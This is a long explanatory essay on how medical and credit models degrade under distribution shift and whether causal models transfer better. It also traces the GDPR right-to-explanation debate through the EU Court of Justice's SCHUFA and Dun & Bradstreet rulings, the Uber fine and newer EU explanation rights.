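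A model's performance can also drop without a move to a new hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 model scored 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a period that ended almost a year later. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, simulated a shift by reweighting existing data so that what was known about a patient before the X-ray no longer predicted what the X-ray showed. The models performed worse under this shift. A hospital can run this kind of test without images from elsewhere.

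### Whether tests or explanations found the fault

In the COVID-19 study, testing on new data revealed the failure, and explanations then helped find its cause. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, or the corners of the image.

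The researchers then tested the letters' effect by swapping them between an X-ray from a COVID-19 patient and one from a patient without the disease. The swap multiplied the detector's estimated odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the patient without the disease and divided them by about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such a large effect.

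Without explanations, a test on new data can miss shortcuts that also work on that data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex even at new hospitals. If men have COVID-19 more often than women at both the old hospital and the new one, a detector can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. In a more dangerous example from Zech and colleagues, a network meant to detect collapsed lungs could instead learn to detect the chest tubes that doctors use to treat them. It might do well at any hospital whose records include treated patients, but miss untreated patients who arrive in the emergency room. A new test set has to resemble the patients for whom the hospital will use the model, and records from another hospital may not.

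Saliency maps can miss shortcuts as well. In the pneumonia study, they highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. But covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, since about 36 of the 49 regions in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95 percent certainty. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without error. The researchers had to look through the images themselves to discover that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, show that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray can act as shortcuts too. These are properties of the whole image, so a map has no particular spot to highlight.

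Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could help warn that a particular prediction is wrong. For each prediction, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image. They then tried to detect errors from the network's confidence, with and without this measure. Adding the measure never improved detection by more than a trivial amount.

In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of one network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half in which the network was more confident reduced this to 42.1 percent, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50.3 percent. At NIH, choosing by the maps slightly raised the error rate. A radiologist might notice problems in a map that this measure misses, such as a highlight on the wrong lung. But there is little evidence that the maps will help a hospital catch errors after a model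 moves to a new site.

### When using a model changes the conditions

Acting on a model's predictions can cause a shift. If a hospital gives extra care to every patient whom a model rates as high-risk, and the care works, fewer of these patients die and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. A new model trained on the later records may then rate similar patients as low-risk, much as the pneumonia models did with patients who had asthma.

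A lender's decisions can make its predictions come true. People it refuses may have to borrow elsewhere at higher rates, which makes them more likely to miss payments. If they do, their records will seem to justify the refusal.

People also adapt to models. To raise a credit score, for example, they may ask for higher credit limits or open accounts they don't need. Lipton writes that FICO and the credit bureau Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings, and even suggest guides for improving them.

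This creates a conflict over disclosure, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Of 1,000 applicants, 800 would repay a loan and 200 would default. The lender approves anyone who uses less than 30 percent of their available credit. It then publishes this rule, and half of the people who fall short, in both groups, get their credit limits raised:

| | Approved applicants who would repay | Approved applicants who would default | Default rate |
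|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 640 | 40 | 5.9% |
| After disclosure | 720 | 120 | 14.3% |

Disclosure helps 80 reliable people whom the lender would have wrongly refused, but it also leads the lender to approve 80 people who will default. If the lender responds by raising interest rates or tightening the rule, some reliable applicants will also pay more or be refused, including those who never tried to influence their score.

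Keeping the rule secret also stops honest applicants from spotting an error in the figure that counted against them. People who can afford a well-informed adviser may learn how to game the rule anyway.

The conflict is more serious for some criteria than for others. A lender risks little by publishing criteria such as late payments, because people can improve that part of their score only by paying on time, which is what the lender wants. The trouble comes mainly from features that people can easily change without becoming more likely to repay. A lender that relies heavily on those features has a weak model even before it publishes anything.

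### Whether causal models transfer better

Many researchers hope that models based on causes will transfer better. Their argument starts from the idea that a cause keeps producing its effect in the same way when other things change. If smoking damages lungs in one city, it should do so in another, even if fewer people smoke there. Under certain assumptions, the model f that predicts an outcome Y from all of its direct causes therefore has the smallest possible worst-case error:

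f_causal = the f that minimises max_Q E_Q[ loss(Y, f(X)) ]

Here Q is any new set of conditions in which someone has changed the features X but not how Y responds to its causes. The guarantee concerns the worst of these conditions, so another model may do better in a particular new hospital.

A model restricted to causes may have to give up a lot of information. In the scanner example, it would have to ignore both the mark and the shadow on the lung, because the mark doesn't cause the disease and the shadow is one of the disease's effects. It would have to rely on things like age and smoking instead.

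Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what a decision-maker must know to cope with change. In their setting, the decision-maker knows what has changed and must choose well without further training. Regret is the amount by which a decision falls short of the best possible one. They proved that, for almost all such problems, if regret is small after every local change to every variable in the environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the decisions alone. If regret is zero, the reconstruction is exact. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can make good decisions after such changes.

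The proof works by finding points where the decision flips. For example, a doctor has to guess whether a randomly chosen patient on a new ward is ill. A share q of the patients have taken a drug that leaves an unknown fraction p of people ill, and the others have all been cured by different means. The chance that the patient is ill is qp, so a perfect doctor switches from guessing "healthy" to guessing "ill" when q passes 1/(2p). If the switch comes at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. The drug's effect can therefore be worked out from the doctor's guesses, whether or not the doctor could explain it.

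The theorem requires good decisions after every possible local change. A chest X-ray system that works in 13 other hospitals has been shown to handle only 13 changes, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has learned what causes disease. The original proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, but according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect it.

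In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested whether models built on causal features predict better in new conditions. They used 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, each with a natural shift between the training data and the test data. The diabetes models, for example, had to make predictions for people of a different race from those in the training data. Nastl and Hardt used published research to identify the features that almost certainly influence each outcome, and a broader set that arguably do. They then trained about 42,000 models, each on one of these two sets or on all the features.

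Models that used all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both the original and new conditions, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, models that used only the clearest causes mostly predicted the more common outcome. Adding features that are effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy under new conditions in all five tasks that had such features. Training methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

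This is partly because the causal models had far fewer features to work with. Only four of the 25 features in the diabetes data counted as clear causes, as did only five of the 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital. Nastl and Hardt also note that if two places differ only in their mix of people, and the same kind of person has the same risk in both, the best possible model for one place is also the best for the other. In that case, dropping features can only make predictions worse.

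In their reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at the three tasks where causal models had done worst. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal were among those whose relationship to the outcome changed most between places, while many of the others were stable. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that unmeasured causes interfered. If so, the study didn't test the theory under the theory's own assumptions. Nastl and Hardt had made a similar point when they said they were challenging how realistic those assumptions are. The reply's findings support that challenge, because a hospital or lender that picked causal features from the published research would face the same difficulties.

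Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which causal features win:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features, and s is 1 in the training data. If r is unrelated to x and averages zero, a model trained on everything learns to predict ax + b·r, while a model trained on x alone predicts ax. When s changes, their average squared errors, apart from the noise, are

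all features: (1 − s)² × V

causal feature only: s² × V

where V is the variance of b·r. The model with all the features is better as long as s stays above ½. In other words, the other features would have to lose more than half of their influence before dropping them paid off. Machlanski and colleagues set s to −1, which reverses the relationship completely, so the causal model won easily. The formula would look the same if r were a second set of causes whose effect had changed, so the simulation shows the value of stable features rather than of causal ones as such.

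These results are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem. In the theorem, a causal model describes how all the relevant variables affect one another, including how a disease produces its symptoms. Someone who knows this can use a symptom where it is reliable and ignore it where it isn't. Nastl and Hardt's causal models left the symptoms out, so they contained no such information.

A few labelled cases from the new place can help to decide which features to keep. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied this approach for linear models in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* Causal knowledge narrows the choice to a few candidate models, perhaps one that uses only the causes of skin cancer and another that adds a symptom that may be equally reliable in both populations, and the new cases are used to choose between them. Kostin and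 colleagues proved that causal knowledge helps in this way only if the candidates' errors in the new place differ by enough to detect with the available cases. It is most useful when the shift is large, because large shifts tend to produce large differences in error.

The scanner example is similar. If the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 50 percent of a new hospital's images, about ten labelled images are usually enough to show that the shadow is the better guide. If the mark agrees in 80 percent, it takes about 300, but picking the wrong model then lowers accuracy by only five percentage points, compared with 35 in the first case.

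## The 2016 debate over a right to explanation in EU law

Of Lipton's five aims, fair and ethical decision-making is most obviously connected to the law. A model that predicts reoffending can score well and still treat defendants differently because of their race. Lipton notes that accuracy scores offer little assurance of fairness, so people concerned about it often ask for interpretable models. In 2016, Goodman and Flaxman's reading of the GDPR suggested that European law would soon support them. Later that year, other researchers at Oxford wrote a reply denying that the GDPR created any right to explanation.

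### What the GDPR says

In the language of the GDPR, a loan applicant is a data subject (the person the data are about) and the lender is a controller (the organisation that decides how to use the data). Five passages bear on whether the lender owes the applicant an explanation:

| Passage | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When a controller collects data from a person, it must disclose any automated decision-making covered by Article 22, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences |
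| Article 14(2)(g) | The same duty applies when the data come from someone else, such as a credit bureau |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person can request the same information at any time |
| Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions |
| Recital 71 | Safeguards for people subject to such decisions should include an explanation |

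Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must provide safeguards that at least let the applicant express a point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Recital 71 lists nearly the same safeguards but adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". None of the articles contains that phrase. Recitals are passages in the preamble of an EU law that guide its interpretation but are not binding, so the dispute was partly about how much the phrase's placement matters.

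### How the explanation ended up in a recital

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already gave people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. In *Minding the machine* (2001), Bygrave called this one of the directive's most innovative provisions and one of the hardest to interpret. The directive also entitled people to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing of their data. Edwards and Veale (2018) write in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that even lawyers took little notice of either right, and hardly anyone went to court over them.

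A directive takes effect through national laws, and these varied. Germany went further than the directive required and let people ask for the main reasons behind an automated decision against them. In France and Britain, companies had to disclose the kinds of information they took into account, but not the exact weight given to each. The GDPR is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state.

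Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, trace how a reference to explanation entered the GDPR. The European Commission's original 2012 proposal did not contain one. A 2013 European Parliament report proposed a binding right to "human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". It also proposed covering decisions that were "predominantly" automated. In 2014 the Council, which represents national governments, suggested moving the explanation to a recital, and it appears there in the final text.

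The move also made the phrase ambiguous. In the Parliament's version, "such assessment" meant an assessment by a human. The recital mentions only "human intervention". When Goodman and Flaxman quoted it, they inserted "algorithmic" before "assessment". The difference matters because an employee who reviews a refusal can explain their own conclusion without knowing how the model produced its prediction.

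### Goodman and Flaxman's argument

The argument for a right to explanation, and for its importance to computer scientists, runs roughly as follows:

1. The GDPR restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people, and requires safeguards where it allows them.
2. According to the recitals, the safeguards include an explanation of the decision.
3. Nobody can explain a learned model's decisions unless a human can understand and describe the trained model.
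4. At a minimum, an explanation must show how the input features relate to the predictions.
5. The more complicated the relationships a model can represent, the harder it is to interpret.
6. The law could therefore force companies to overhaul widely used techniques.

The second step had the weakest legal basis because it relied on a recital. In a later version of the paper, Goodman and Flaxman instead based the right on the "meaningful information" required by Articles 13 and 14.

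The third step draws on the last of Burrell's three sources of opacity, the mismatch between a model's calculations and human reasoning. Neither disclosure nor plain language can remove this mismatch, so Goodman and Flaxman thought the law would affect the choice of model as well as the paperwork.

The paper presents the fifth step as obvious. It describes linear models as easy to interpret but able to represent only simple relationships, random forests as harder to interpret, and neural networks as possibly the hardest of all. It offers no measurements to support this ranking. Earlier comparisons showed that a linear model can be unreadable when its features are heavily processed, and that choosing a readable model can reduce accuracy by almost nothing or by a great deal.

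The fourth step also requires less than the third. An engineer can learn how features relate to predictions by changing the inputs and watching the outputs, without understanding the trained model. Goodman and Flaxman themselves call such methods promising. If these methods satisfy the law, a lender could keep using its model of 1,414 trees.

### Two ways to read a ban on discrimination

Goodman and Flaxman gave as much attention to discrimination as to explanation. The GDPR restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's race, religion or health. If the restriction covers only features that record this data directly, it achieves little, because a lender can drop race from its model and still use neighbourhood, which may reveal much the same information.

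A broader reading would also cover every feature correlated with the sensitive ones. Goodman and Flaxman think nobody could comply with that reading when the dataset is large enough. They mention consultants who told a conference of actuaries that purchasing records and similar data could predict the health of life insurance applicants about as accurately as a medical exam.

Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a lender has 101 yes-or-no features, and each correctly indicates whether an applicant belongs to a minority only 60 percent of the time, for members and non-members alike. If the features err independently, a majority vote among them is right about 98 percent of the time. No single feature looks suspicious, so the lender would have to remove nearly all of them to prevent this.

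The lender could instead check the model's decisions for differences between groups. This avoids judging each feature, but the lender needs to know applicants' race or religion, which are among the data the law restricts.

### A fair dataset and an unfair decision

A simulation in the later version of Goodman and Flaxman's paper shows that a lender can discriminate even when its records reflect no past discrimination. Everyone in the simulated population has a 95 percent chance of repaying, regardless of group. The lender fits a model to a random sample of 500 people and estimates each group's chance of repayment. To be cautious, it lends only if the lower end of the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval is above 90 percent. When the minority makes up less than 30 percent of the population, the lender refuses its members and approves everyone else.

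The reason is that smaller groups have wider confidence intervals. Logistic regression works with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If exactly 95 percent of the n people sampled from a group repaid, the lower end of the interval is

ln(0.95 / 0.05) − 1.96 / √(n × 0.95 × 0.05)

To get a loan, the group needs this to exceed ln(0.90 / 0.10), which takes at least 145 people, or 29 percent of the sample. Converted back into probabilities, the lower ends are:

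| Minority's share of the sample | Lower end for the minority | Lower end for the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.2% | 92.6% |
| 20% | 88.5% | 92.4% |
| 30% | 90.1% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 91.5% | 91.5% |

The threshold depends on the number of people, not on their share of the population. With 5,000 records, a minority of 3 percent would be large enough. Collecting more data would therefore solve this problem, but not the problem of records that reflect real discrimination.

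The example is also a difficult test for explanations. The predicted chance of repayment is 95 percent for both groups, so an explanation of the prediction would correctly show that group membership made no difference. The discrimination comes from the lender's cautious rule for turning predictions into loans. Goodman and Flaxman wanted an explanation to show whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant. Here it would have to cover the lender's rule as well as the model's output.

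### The case against the right

Wachter and colleagues begin by separating what an explanation is about from when someone gives it. For a credit score, the possibilities are:

| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works in general | The types of data it uses and what a score can affect | The same |
| Why it reached this decision | Impossible, except for simple models that the lender has fully disclosed | The applicant's score, the features that counted and their weights |

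People who spoke of a right to explanation usually meant a right to be told the reasons for a specific decision after it was made. Wachter and colleagues looked for a basis for such a right in three parts of the GDPR.

Article 22 lists safeguards without mentioning an explanation. Recital 71 mentions one, but the EU's Court of Justice had held that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot be one. Wachter and colleagues think the list of safeguards needs no interpretation. They also infer from the drafting history that lawmakers left the explanation out deliberately, and argue that it would be unfair to fine companies for breaching a duty the law never clearly stated.

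Articles 13 and 14 require the lender to inform people around the time it obtains their data. The lender has not yet made a decision, so it can only give information about the system in general.

Article 15 is a better candidate, because an applicant can use it after a refusal. But it has the same wording as the other two articles, including a reference to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests that it too concerns future consequences rather than a decision already made. Wachter and colleagues also expected courts to rule as they had before. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the credit bureau SCHUFA must disclose the data it used about a person, but could keep its formula, weights and comparison groups secret.

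Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi conclude that the GDPR gives people only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. Even this right covers few decisions, because all the relevant provisions concern decisions made "solely" by automated means. In the 2014 German SCHUFA case, the court found no automated decision because the score only helped a human to decide. A lender might therefore escape the rules by having a clerk confirm hundreds of refusals a day.

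The paper denies that a right to explanation exists, though less absolutely than its title suggests. It says that courts might later recognise one, most plausibly because people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand. This is probably the best argument for the right. Under an earlier British law, a person who contested a decision could only demand a new one, with no way to judge what was wrong with the first.

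### The meaning of "meaningful information"

In another 2017 paper, *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles thought both sides had neglected the most important words, which require the lender to provide meaningful information about the logic of a decision. They argue that this requirement gives the applicant a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. They complain that Wachter and colleagues define the right narrowly, reject that version, and then accept a right to general explanations under another name.

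On Selbst and Powles's reading, the information must be meaningful to the applicant, who probably has no technical training. It must also be useful enough to let people exercise their legal rights, for example by helping an applicant judge whether they have a discrimination claim. Selbst and Powles prefer this test to a fixed list of what the information must contain, which might rule out a neural network that a company could usefully explain in some other way.

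They also reject the division between general and specific explanations. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so someone with a complete account of the model and an applicant's data can work out the decision even before the lender announces it.

That is correct, but the distinction still matters in practice. Anyone with all 1,414 trees can work out that the model refuses an applicant and still not know why in any useful sense. For a model this large, it may be much easier to provide a few facts about one decision than to explain the whole model. Incomplete general explanations, on the other hand, can leave out too much. "We consider income and debt" is true whether a lender requires both to be satisfactory or only one, so an applicant can't tell from it what went wrong.

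Selbst and Powles would say such a statement isn't meaningful. In their similar example, average feature importance may inform a typical applicant but not an unusual one. Their test therefore helps the applicant more than the point about fixed outputs does, because it depends on whether this person can use the information.

They are also right to be cautious about the drafting history. Negotiators may have dropped the reference to an explanation from Article 22 because they couldn't agree on it, or because they thought other articles already covered it. Wachter and colleagues are also inconsistent about recitals, giving little weight to the one that mentions explanations while relying on other recitals to protect trade secrets.

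In another reply from 2017, the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued for a right to "legibility", meaning that people should be able to understand both how an algorithm is built and how an organisation uses it. The right to understand its use would cover the cautious lending rule in Goodman and Flaxman's simulation. Malgieri and Comandé also argued that a decision can count as solely automated even if a human is nominally involved.

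Europe's data protection authorities took a similar view of human involvement. Their 2017 draft guidelines, which Selbst and Powles quote, required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. This requirement addresses the problem of a clerk who confirms every decision, but the experiments on trust showed that even a conscientious reviewer may miss the model's mistakes.

The authorities were less demanding about the content of an explanation. They said a company should find simple ways to tell people the reasons for a decision or the criteria behind it, without necessarily disclosing the algorithm. A 2018 post on a University of Oxford law blog infers that a company must know its own criteria, so its model can't be a complete black box. The inference is sound but limited, because a lender can know every feature its model uses without knowing how they combine.

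The draft guidelines also gave Wachter and colleagues some support by describing Article 15 as a more general form of oversight than a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The Court of Justice first ruled on these questions in the 2020s and read the law more broadly than Wachter and colleagues had.

### Whether an explanation is the right remedy

Edwards and Veale focused more on whether the right would help than on whether it existed. They pointed out that people rarely use their existing right to request the data companies hold about them, and that those who succeed are mainly journalists and insiders. A refused applicant would have to request an explanation, understand it and then pursue a complaint, often without legal aid.

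The explanation may also leave out what the applicant needs to know. Most discrimination by algorithms is unintentional, and it may become visible only when someone compares many people's results. In the simulation, a lender could truthfully tell a minority applicant that the lower end of the estimate was 84.2 percent and that the lender required 90. The applicant would have no reason to suspect discrimination without knowing that majority applicants with the same chance of repaying got 92.6.

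Edwards and Veale compare the right to explanation with online consent, where people agree to privacy policies they haven't read and companies can then point to their agreement. Edwards and Veale warn of a similar "transparency fallacy", in which companies hand out explanations and everyone assumes the problem is under control. They would put more effort into preventing bad decisions, for instance by making organisations assess a system's risks before using it.

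These are strong objections to relying on explanations to uncover discrimination, but they are less convincing for mistakes about one person. If a lender has recorded three missed payments that never happened, a study of the whole population is unlikely to reveal the error, whereas the applicant would recognise it immediately.

Edwards and Veale also describe a law that avoids some of the GDPR's gaps. Since 2016, French public authorities have had to explain individual decisions they make with the help of an algorithm, even when a human takes the final decision. On request, they must disclose:

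- how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way
- which data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations the algorithm carried out

This is far more specific than "meaningful information", but it doesn't apply to private lenders. The weights would also be of little use if the features were mixtures that nobody can interpret.

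### What the debate asked of explanations

The dispute gave computer scientists a fairly definite idea of what kind of explanation to produce. Goodman and Flaxman had asked for the relation between features and predictions, and Recital 71 refers to an explanation of "the decision". Feature attribution methods from the same period, such as LIME and SHAP, meet both descriptions by giving each feature a share in a single prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell then proposed counterfactual explanations with the GDPR in mind. These also concern one person's features, but they avoid the legal and technical obstacles to opening the model.

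An explanation in this form can still be useless to the person who receives it. Lipton asked how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and not "merely appeasing". Since the new rules also called for decisions that people could contest, Lipton suggested that a useful explanation must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions, which evidence could show to be wrong. It must also offer a natural way to contest those propositions and to change the decision if they prove false.

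"Your application did not meet our criteria" fails the first condition because no evidence the applicant could produce would count against it. "We refused you because our records show three missed payments" meets the condition because it makes two claims that can be checked. The applicant can check the missed payments against bank statements, and someone with access to the model can check whether they led to the refusal by changing the entry and running the model again. A SHAP value of −0.3 for income is also falsifiable, but only by someone who has the model and knows which reference applicants the software used.

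The second condition depends on the lender more than on the explanation. Suppose the applicant proves that the missed payments never happened, and correcting the record would lower the predicted risk of default from 8 percent to 3 percent, low enough for approval. The correction does little for the applicant unless the lender must run the model again and someone there has the authority to grant the loan.

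## What courts and lawmakers have made of the right since

The scholars who argued about the GDPR in 2016 and 2017 had to guess how the EU's Court of Justice would read it. The court has since decided two cases in which a company turned a customer away because of a credit score that another company had calculated.

### When a score counts as a decision

The first case involved SCHUFA, the German credit bureau whose formula a German court had allowed to stay secret in 2014. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the features and their weights secret. It also argued that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to it, because it only supplied information and the bank had made the decision.

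In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the credit bureau would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender usually couldn't give one because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

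This ruling goes against the narrow reading by Wachter and colleagues, who had expected courts to exclude scores that merely help a human decide. It also treats Article 22 as a ban, which a company can break even if no customer objects. But the ruling sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". It also doesn't directly settle the case of a lender that builds its own model and has a clerk confirm the results. That case still depends on whether the clerk really decides anything.

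### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU decided the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a phone contract costing €10 a month to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. According to an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, she could not be relied on to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the Austrian court found that she could not tell from this how the agency had arrived at her score.

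That ruling was final, but the agency disclosed nothing new. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had already done enough. CK then sued the city, and the Vienna administrative court had to work out what the agency was required to disclose to her.

It also noticed that the agency's account didn't fit the facts. The score the agency sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't pay €10 a month, so the agency seemed to have explained a different calculation.

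The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the agency should disclose:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages

The expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could then check whether the agency had used the formula it disclosed. The Vienna court thought only this disclosure would let anyone verify the agency's account, and asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required it.

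### A "genuine right to an explanation"

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism behind an automated decision and its result. The court reasoned that Article 22 lets people contest automated decisions, but that they can't make full use of this right unless they first understand the reasons for the decision. It said the main purpose of the information due under Article 15 is to let them use that right effectively. The judges also pointed to Recital 71, which mentions an explanation.

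Goodman and Flaxman were therefore right on the main question of the 2016 debate, though the court's reasoning is closer to Selbst and Powles's. The court found the right in the words "meaningful information" and used the recital only to interpret them. It also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR use words for "useful", the Romanian one uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones stress importance. The court decided that these meanings complement each other, which supports Selbst and Powles's view that the information must be useful to the person who receives it.

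Wachter and colleagues had expected Article 15 to give people only general information about a system, and the court rejected that reading. But they had also predicted that a court might derive a right to explanation from the right to contest a decision, and the court very nearly did so.

### What the explanation has to contain

The agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a concise and intelligible form. According to the court, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, adds that she must also be able to understand how the agency used it.

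The ruling gives some support to both sides of the old debate. It doesn't force companies to give up complicated models, as Goodman and Flaxman had warned the law might. A lender could keep its 1,414 trees if it can give each applicant a short, true account of how the model used their data. That may still be hard, and a lender that can't do it would have to change its model or stop relying on it alone.

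The court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This was the court's main example of how to comply with the right, and it is close to the counterfactual explanations proposed by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, two of whom are among the right's best-known critics.

The suggestion still leaves some room for bad explanations. The earlier model approves applicants with an income of at least $30,000 and debts of at most $10,000. The applicant with an income of $25,000 and debts of $12,000 could truthfully be told that no higher income would have changed the result and that no lower debt would have either. Each statement is true when only one feature changes, but together they suggest that the case is hopeless, even though the applicant would have qualified by changing both. A court that adopts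 the suggestion should ask for at least one combination of changes that would have been enough.

### Who checks that the explanation is true

The expert's list was meant to give CK enough material to catch the agency in a false statement, while the court's standard was meant to produce an account that a person without technical training can follow. An account short enough for CK to follow will rarely contain enough detail for her to test it.

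The court did hold that she has a separate right to see her personal data and check whether they are correct, including the credit profile that the agency created and sent to the phone company. If that profile differs from the score she received, the agency has to explain the difference. Because the agency must describe what it "actually applied", a plausible account of a calculation it never used would break the law, however clearly it was written.

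If the agency thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. The expert's list of other people's scores could go through the same procedure.

This holding is a compromise. The formula may remain secret from CK, much as in the German ruling of 2014, but the agency can no longer settle the matter by calling it a trade secret. An Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance. Wachter and colleagues had cited the GDPR's recitals in favour of trade secrets. The court relied on the same recitals, including a sentence against refusing "all information".

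The Court of Justice interprets EU law but doesn't decide the dispute itself, so the case went back to the court in Vienna. That court had to determine, without applying the general exclusion for trade secrets, what the agency must tell CK. By then, more than five years had passed since she first won. The Court of Justice's interpretation also binds courts in other member states.

### The fine against Uber

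Companies will not worry much about a right that takes this long to enforce unless regulators punish them for ignoring it. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low.

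The authority found that these were fully automated decisions of the kind Article 22 prohibits, and that Uber had not told drivers as much about them as Article 13 requires. Uber has ended the practices and has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

Neither finding depends on the right that the Court of Justice recognised in CK's case, and even Wachter and colleagues accepted the duty to inform people under Article 13. The fine therefore shows that breaking the less controversial parts of the law can be expensive. Even an accurate explanation, such as "your ratings were too low", would not have made Uber's decision to close a driver's account lawful.

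The case also supports some of Edwards and Veale's doubts about leaving enforcement to individuals. It began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French authority passed the case to the Dutch one because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The incidents dated from 2018 to 2022, so some drivers had waited eight years by the time of the fine. The fine goes to the Dutch state, and drivers must claim any compensation separately.

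### Two newer rights

Since the GDPR, EU lawmakers have written two more rights to explanation, this time in binding articles. One is in Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the other in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023. The table compares them with the GDPR right as the Court of Justice now reads it:

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
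|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision with such effects, based on the output of a high-risk AI system, that the person thinks harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | A check of someone's ability to repay that involves automated processing of personal data |
| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | The lender |
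| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
| Starting date | May 2018 | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice | November 2026 |

The biggest change, shown in the first row, is that both newer rights apply even if a human makes the final decision, so a lender can't avoid them by having a clerk confirm each refusal. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, applicants can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. This makes the directive's right the most useful of the three for an ordinary borrower, though it doesn't cover mortgages or loans above €100,000. The directive takes effect through national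 laws, which may differ in detail.

Article 86 covers more areas of life. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit among the high-risk uses. But Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A refused borrower will usually do better with the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 probably helps people most when a human uses an AI system's output to make a decision about them in a field without its own law, such as when a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading a computer's ranking.

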